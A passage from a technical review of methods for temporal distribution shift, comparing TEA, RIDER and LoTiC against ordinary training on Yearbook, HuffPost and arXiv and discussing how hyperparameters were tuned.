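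These gains are small but all in the same direction, and they also appear on rotated digits and both versions of CLEAR. They could still depend on access to past data, which Madaan, Chopra and Cho do not allow. Their models see only the current period, whereas TEA's base network trains on all past data at once. When Liu and colleagues supplied the periods one at a time, they let TEA keep 10% of the old data. TEA then beat incremental training by 0.4 to 2.8 points, but part of that gain may come from revisiting old examples.

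The evidence therefore supports two modest claims, that carefully averaging models from past periods can improve slightly on the latest model, and that continuing the latest change in the weights makes predictions worse. A direct test would add TEA to Madaan, Chopra and Cho's experiment, with the same repeated cuts and access to old data.

### Five ERM scores on the same portraits

Yearbook results are especially hard to compare between papers, because ordinary training alone scores anywhere from 79.5% to 92.1%.

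| Source | Training years | Test years | ERM accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yao and colleagues | 1930–1970 | 1971–2013 | 79.5 |
| *Optimal Empirical Risk Minimization under Temporal Distribution Shifts* | 1930–1970 | 1971–2013 | 80.9 |
| *Parameter-Efficient Temporal Domain Generalization* | 1930–1969 | 1970–2013 | 86.2 |
| Liu and colleagues | 1930–1993 | 1994–2013 | 88.5 |
| Madaan, Chopra and Cho | All years up to each cut | The next 10 years | 92.1 |

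The scores in the first two rows differ by less than the variation between training runs, and the second score comes from networks that Yao and colleagues published. The 86.2% comes from the pretrained network DINOv2. The other scores all come from the same kind of small convolutional network, so most of the difference between them must come from the split and the training.

Distance in time is one reason accuracy differs between the splits. Wild-Time's test years are on average 22 years after the cut, compared with about 10 in Liu and colleagues' split and between 5 and 6 in Madaan, Chopra and Cho's. Accuracy is higher in the splits where the test years are closer to the cut.

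The choice of years also makes the problem easier for Liu and colleagues' model. Portraits from around 1980 seem to be hard for any model, and Wild-Time uses them for testing, while Liu and colleagues use them for training. Their training set also has about 25,000 portraits, compared with about 15,000 in Wild-Time, and already includes long-haired boys.

TEA lost its advantage on the portraits when the data were split at the earlier year again. In *Parameter-Efficient Temporal Domain Generalization*, Cai, Song and colleagues tested TEA with DINOv2 on portraits from 1970 onwards. Its error rate was 14.4%, compared with 13.8% for ERM and 11.7% for incremental fine-tuning. The order was the same with a larger DINOv2. The change of network may also have contributed, and these researchers were promoting a competing method. Even so, TEA's gain of 7.5 points on one split of the years is weak evidence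 that it would help on another.

### How much weight to give each past year

Choosing between pooled data and the latest period is a question of weights. In *Optimal Empirical Risk Minimization under Temporal Distribution Shifts*, Jeong, Johari and colleagues derive the best weights under a model of random drift. They assume that each period makes every kind of example more or less common by a random factor W, and that factors in nearby periods tend to be similar. If training gives weight β_k to data from k periods ago, the expected extra error in the next period is proportional to

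E[(W_{T+1} − Σ β_k W_{T+1−k})²] + Σ β_k² r_k

where r_k is larger for periods with fewer examples. The first term is small when the weighted past resembles the future. The second is small when the weights are spread over many examples.

Three common rules follow as special cases. If the samples are small and the drift is slight, the second term dominates and it is best to pool all the data. If the samples are large, it is best either to rely mostly on the latest period or to use weights that shrink exponentially with age, depending on how the random factors evolve.

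Their method, RIDER, mixes the three rules. With four past periods, it might put 40% on pooling, 20% on the latest period, and 40% on weights that halve with each period of age. The periods' total weights, from newest to oldest, are then 51%, 21%, 15% and 13%. Cross-validation sets the proportions and the rate of decay.

RIDER treats whatever remains after predictable trends as random, and its weights are never negative, so it cannot extrapolate a trend.

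When Jeong and colleagues used these weights to train a new classifier on top of Wild-Time's Yearbook networks, ERM's accuracy rose from 80.9% to 84.0%, and CORAL's from 75.8% to 81.3%. But they compared each reweighted classifier only with the original network, not with the same new classifier trained on equally weighted years, so we can't tell how much of the gain comes from the weights and how much from the extra training.

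Two other experiments make that comparison. On 15 stock indices, RIDER predicted the next day's volatility better than pooled data or the latest ten weeks, but no better than ordinary exponential weights. In the other experiment, RIDER predicted the length of New York taxi rides in late December 2022 from the three previous Decembers, and did better than both pooled data and the latest year. The researchers used November data to measure how similar the years were. RIDER usually gave no weight to 2020, the first year of the pandemic, and slightly more to 2019 than to 2021. The most recent year is therefore not always the most useful, which is a problem for any rule that weights data only by age.

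### Predicting 64 numbers instead of a whole network

Extrapolation is also easier when there are fewer numbers to predict. LoRA, a common way to fine-tune large models, leaves the original weight matrix unchanged and adds to it the product of two thin matrices, BA. For a 768 by 768 weight matrix, B and A together have 12,288 entries instead of 589,824.

Fitting a separate B and A to each period does not give a clear path to extend, because many pairs have the same product. Doubling B and halving A, for instance, changes every entry but not the update. In *Parameter-Efficient Temporal Domain Generalization*, Cai, Song and colleagues therefore keep B and A the same for all periods and put a small matrix F between them:

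update at time t = B · F_t · A, with F_t = exp(tW)

The LoTiC method learns B, A and W together from all the training periods. For a future date, it only has to compute a new F_t, an 8-by-8 matrix. The matrix exponential exp(tW) can describe steady rotation, growth or decay.

This form suits artificial data that rotate by 18 degrees per period. On one such task, two interlocking crescents of points, LoTiC's error rate was 0.6%, compared with 18.5% for ERM. The real datasets are a harder test. The table gives error rates on later periods, in percent.

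| Dataset and network | ERM | Incremental | TEA | LoTiC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yearbook, smaller DINOv2 | 13.8 | 11.7 | 14.4 | 9.3 |
| Yearbook, larger DINOv2 | 12.5 | 10.9 | 13.8 | 6.1 |
| HuffPost, DistilBERT | 29.2 | 29.1 | 30.1 | 28.4 |
| HuffPost, Qwen3 | 30.7 | 31.8 | 29.7 | 27.9 |
| HuffPost, LLaMA-3 | 19.3 | 19.5 | 19.3 | 19.0 |
| arXiv, DistilBERT | 54.1 | 56.9 | 53.4 | 51.8 |
| arXiv, Qwen3 | 53.2 | 54.5 | 51.1 | 48.4 |
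| arXiv, LLaMA-3 | 43.5 | 41.8 | 42.8 | 42.6 |

LoTiC beats ERM in every row, and its gains on Yearbook are much larger than the variation between runs, which is under a point. These are the best results so far for a method that extrapolates part of a network's weights. With LLaMA-3, the largest model, its advantage over ERM shrinks to less than a point, and incremental training does best on arXiv.

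TEA beats ERM by 0.7 to 2.1 points with all three language models on arXiv, which supports Liu and colleagues' finding on that dataset. On HuffPost, TEA does better than ERM with one model, worse with another and the same with the third.

Cai, Song and colleagues did not run LoTiC with the periods shuffled, so some of its gain might come from the shape of the update or the way it trains, as most of TEA's gain on Yearbook did. The experiment would take little compute, since LoTiC trains at most about half a percent more weights than LoRA.

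### The dispute over tuning on future data

Every method here has settings that control how heavily it relies on the recent past or a trend. Madaan, Chopra and Cho object that papers on DRAIN, continuous-time models and time vectors do not make clear how these settings were chosen. They object most to time vectors, which use unlabelled text from the target period to build the model and labelled examples from that period to tune it.

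Using labelled examples from the target period is more serious than using unlabelled text from it, because anyone who had enough labelled examples could train on them. Unlabelled text from this year is often available, so a method that needs it solves a real problem, although an easier one than predicting an unseen year.

Madaan, Chopra and Cho's rule of testing each setting on the current period avoids this, but they may not have followed it everywhere. Their appendix gives one downscaling factor for T5-small, 0.956892, for every month in both news tasks. Choosing the factor separately each month would be very unlikely to give the same six digits every time, and a single choice for all months may have used data from later months.

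The same question arises for TEA. Liu and colleagues set r to 5 on Yearbook, rotated digits and the text datasets, 1 on FMoW-Time and 0.5 on CLEAR, but do not explain the choice. They hold out a random tenth of each training period for validation. This data can show which average works best over the past as a whole, but not how strongly to favour the experts nearest to the future. On HuffPost, where TEA beats ERM by only 0.6 points, a lucky choice of r could account for much of the gain.

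Cai, Song and colleagues say that they chose all settings on data from the training years and never selected a model by its future performance. LoTiC's error rate still depends on how it models the change in F_t. On Yearbook with the smaller DINOv2, the error rate is 9.3% with the matrix exponential, 11.5% with a small network that computes F_t from the date, and 12.9% with a recurrent network. Plain incremental fine-tuning, which ignores the trend and keeps training on the newest portraits, gives 11.7%, so someone who had picked the recurrent version in 1970 would have done better with fine-tuning.
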